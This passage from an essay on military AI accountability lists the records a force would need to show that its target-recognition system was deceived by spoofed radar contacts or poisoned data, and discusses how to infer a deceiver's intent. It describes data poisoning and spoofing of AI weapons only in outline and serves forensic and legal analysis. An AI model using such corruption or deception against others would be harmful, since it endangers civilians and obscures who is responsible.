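The force that fired usually holds the best evidence, as Kwik points out, since it has the weapon and its data. It also has an interest in the outcome. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, warns in Articles of War's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that an opponent whose corrupted AI harms civilians may try to shift the blame to the United States. A force that really was deceived would need records good enough to convince people who suspect it of doing the same. These would include:

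- the raw radar signal, because a log of contacts and tracks doesn't show whether a jammer produced them
- the exact version of the recognition model, with its settings, labels and confidence scores
- readings from other sensors, including any that were switched off or broken
- what the console displayed, which alarms sounded, and who approved the shot and when
- warnings about known weaknesses, and who had read them
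- the missile's path and the place where it or its debris landed

Davit Khachatryan would add the options the force considered or rejected, and how it weighed military advantage against civilian harm. Without this information, investigators can tell what the weapon did but not whether the decision to use it was reasonable.

The raw signal is the hardest item to keep because a receiver that takes 100 million samples a second, at four bytes each, produces 400 megabytes a second, or about 1.4 terabytes an hour. A force could instead keep only the last ten minutes, about 240 gigabytes, and save them permanently whenever a weapon fires. All the clocks also have to agree. If one is off by a second, an aircraft flying at 300 metres per second will appear 300 metres out of place, which is enough to make investigators match a contact to the wrong aircraft.

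Even complete records from the firing side wouldn't prove what the deceiver intended. Kwik suggests inferring intent from the technique, since a deceiver with precise control over a weapon's errors probably wanted the result. If a phantom reappeared over the same village after each missile fell there, that would be strong evidence of intent. A phantom that appeared only once would be much weaker evidence, and the transmitter could be gone before anyone looked for it.
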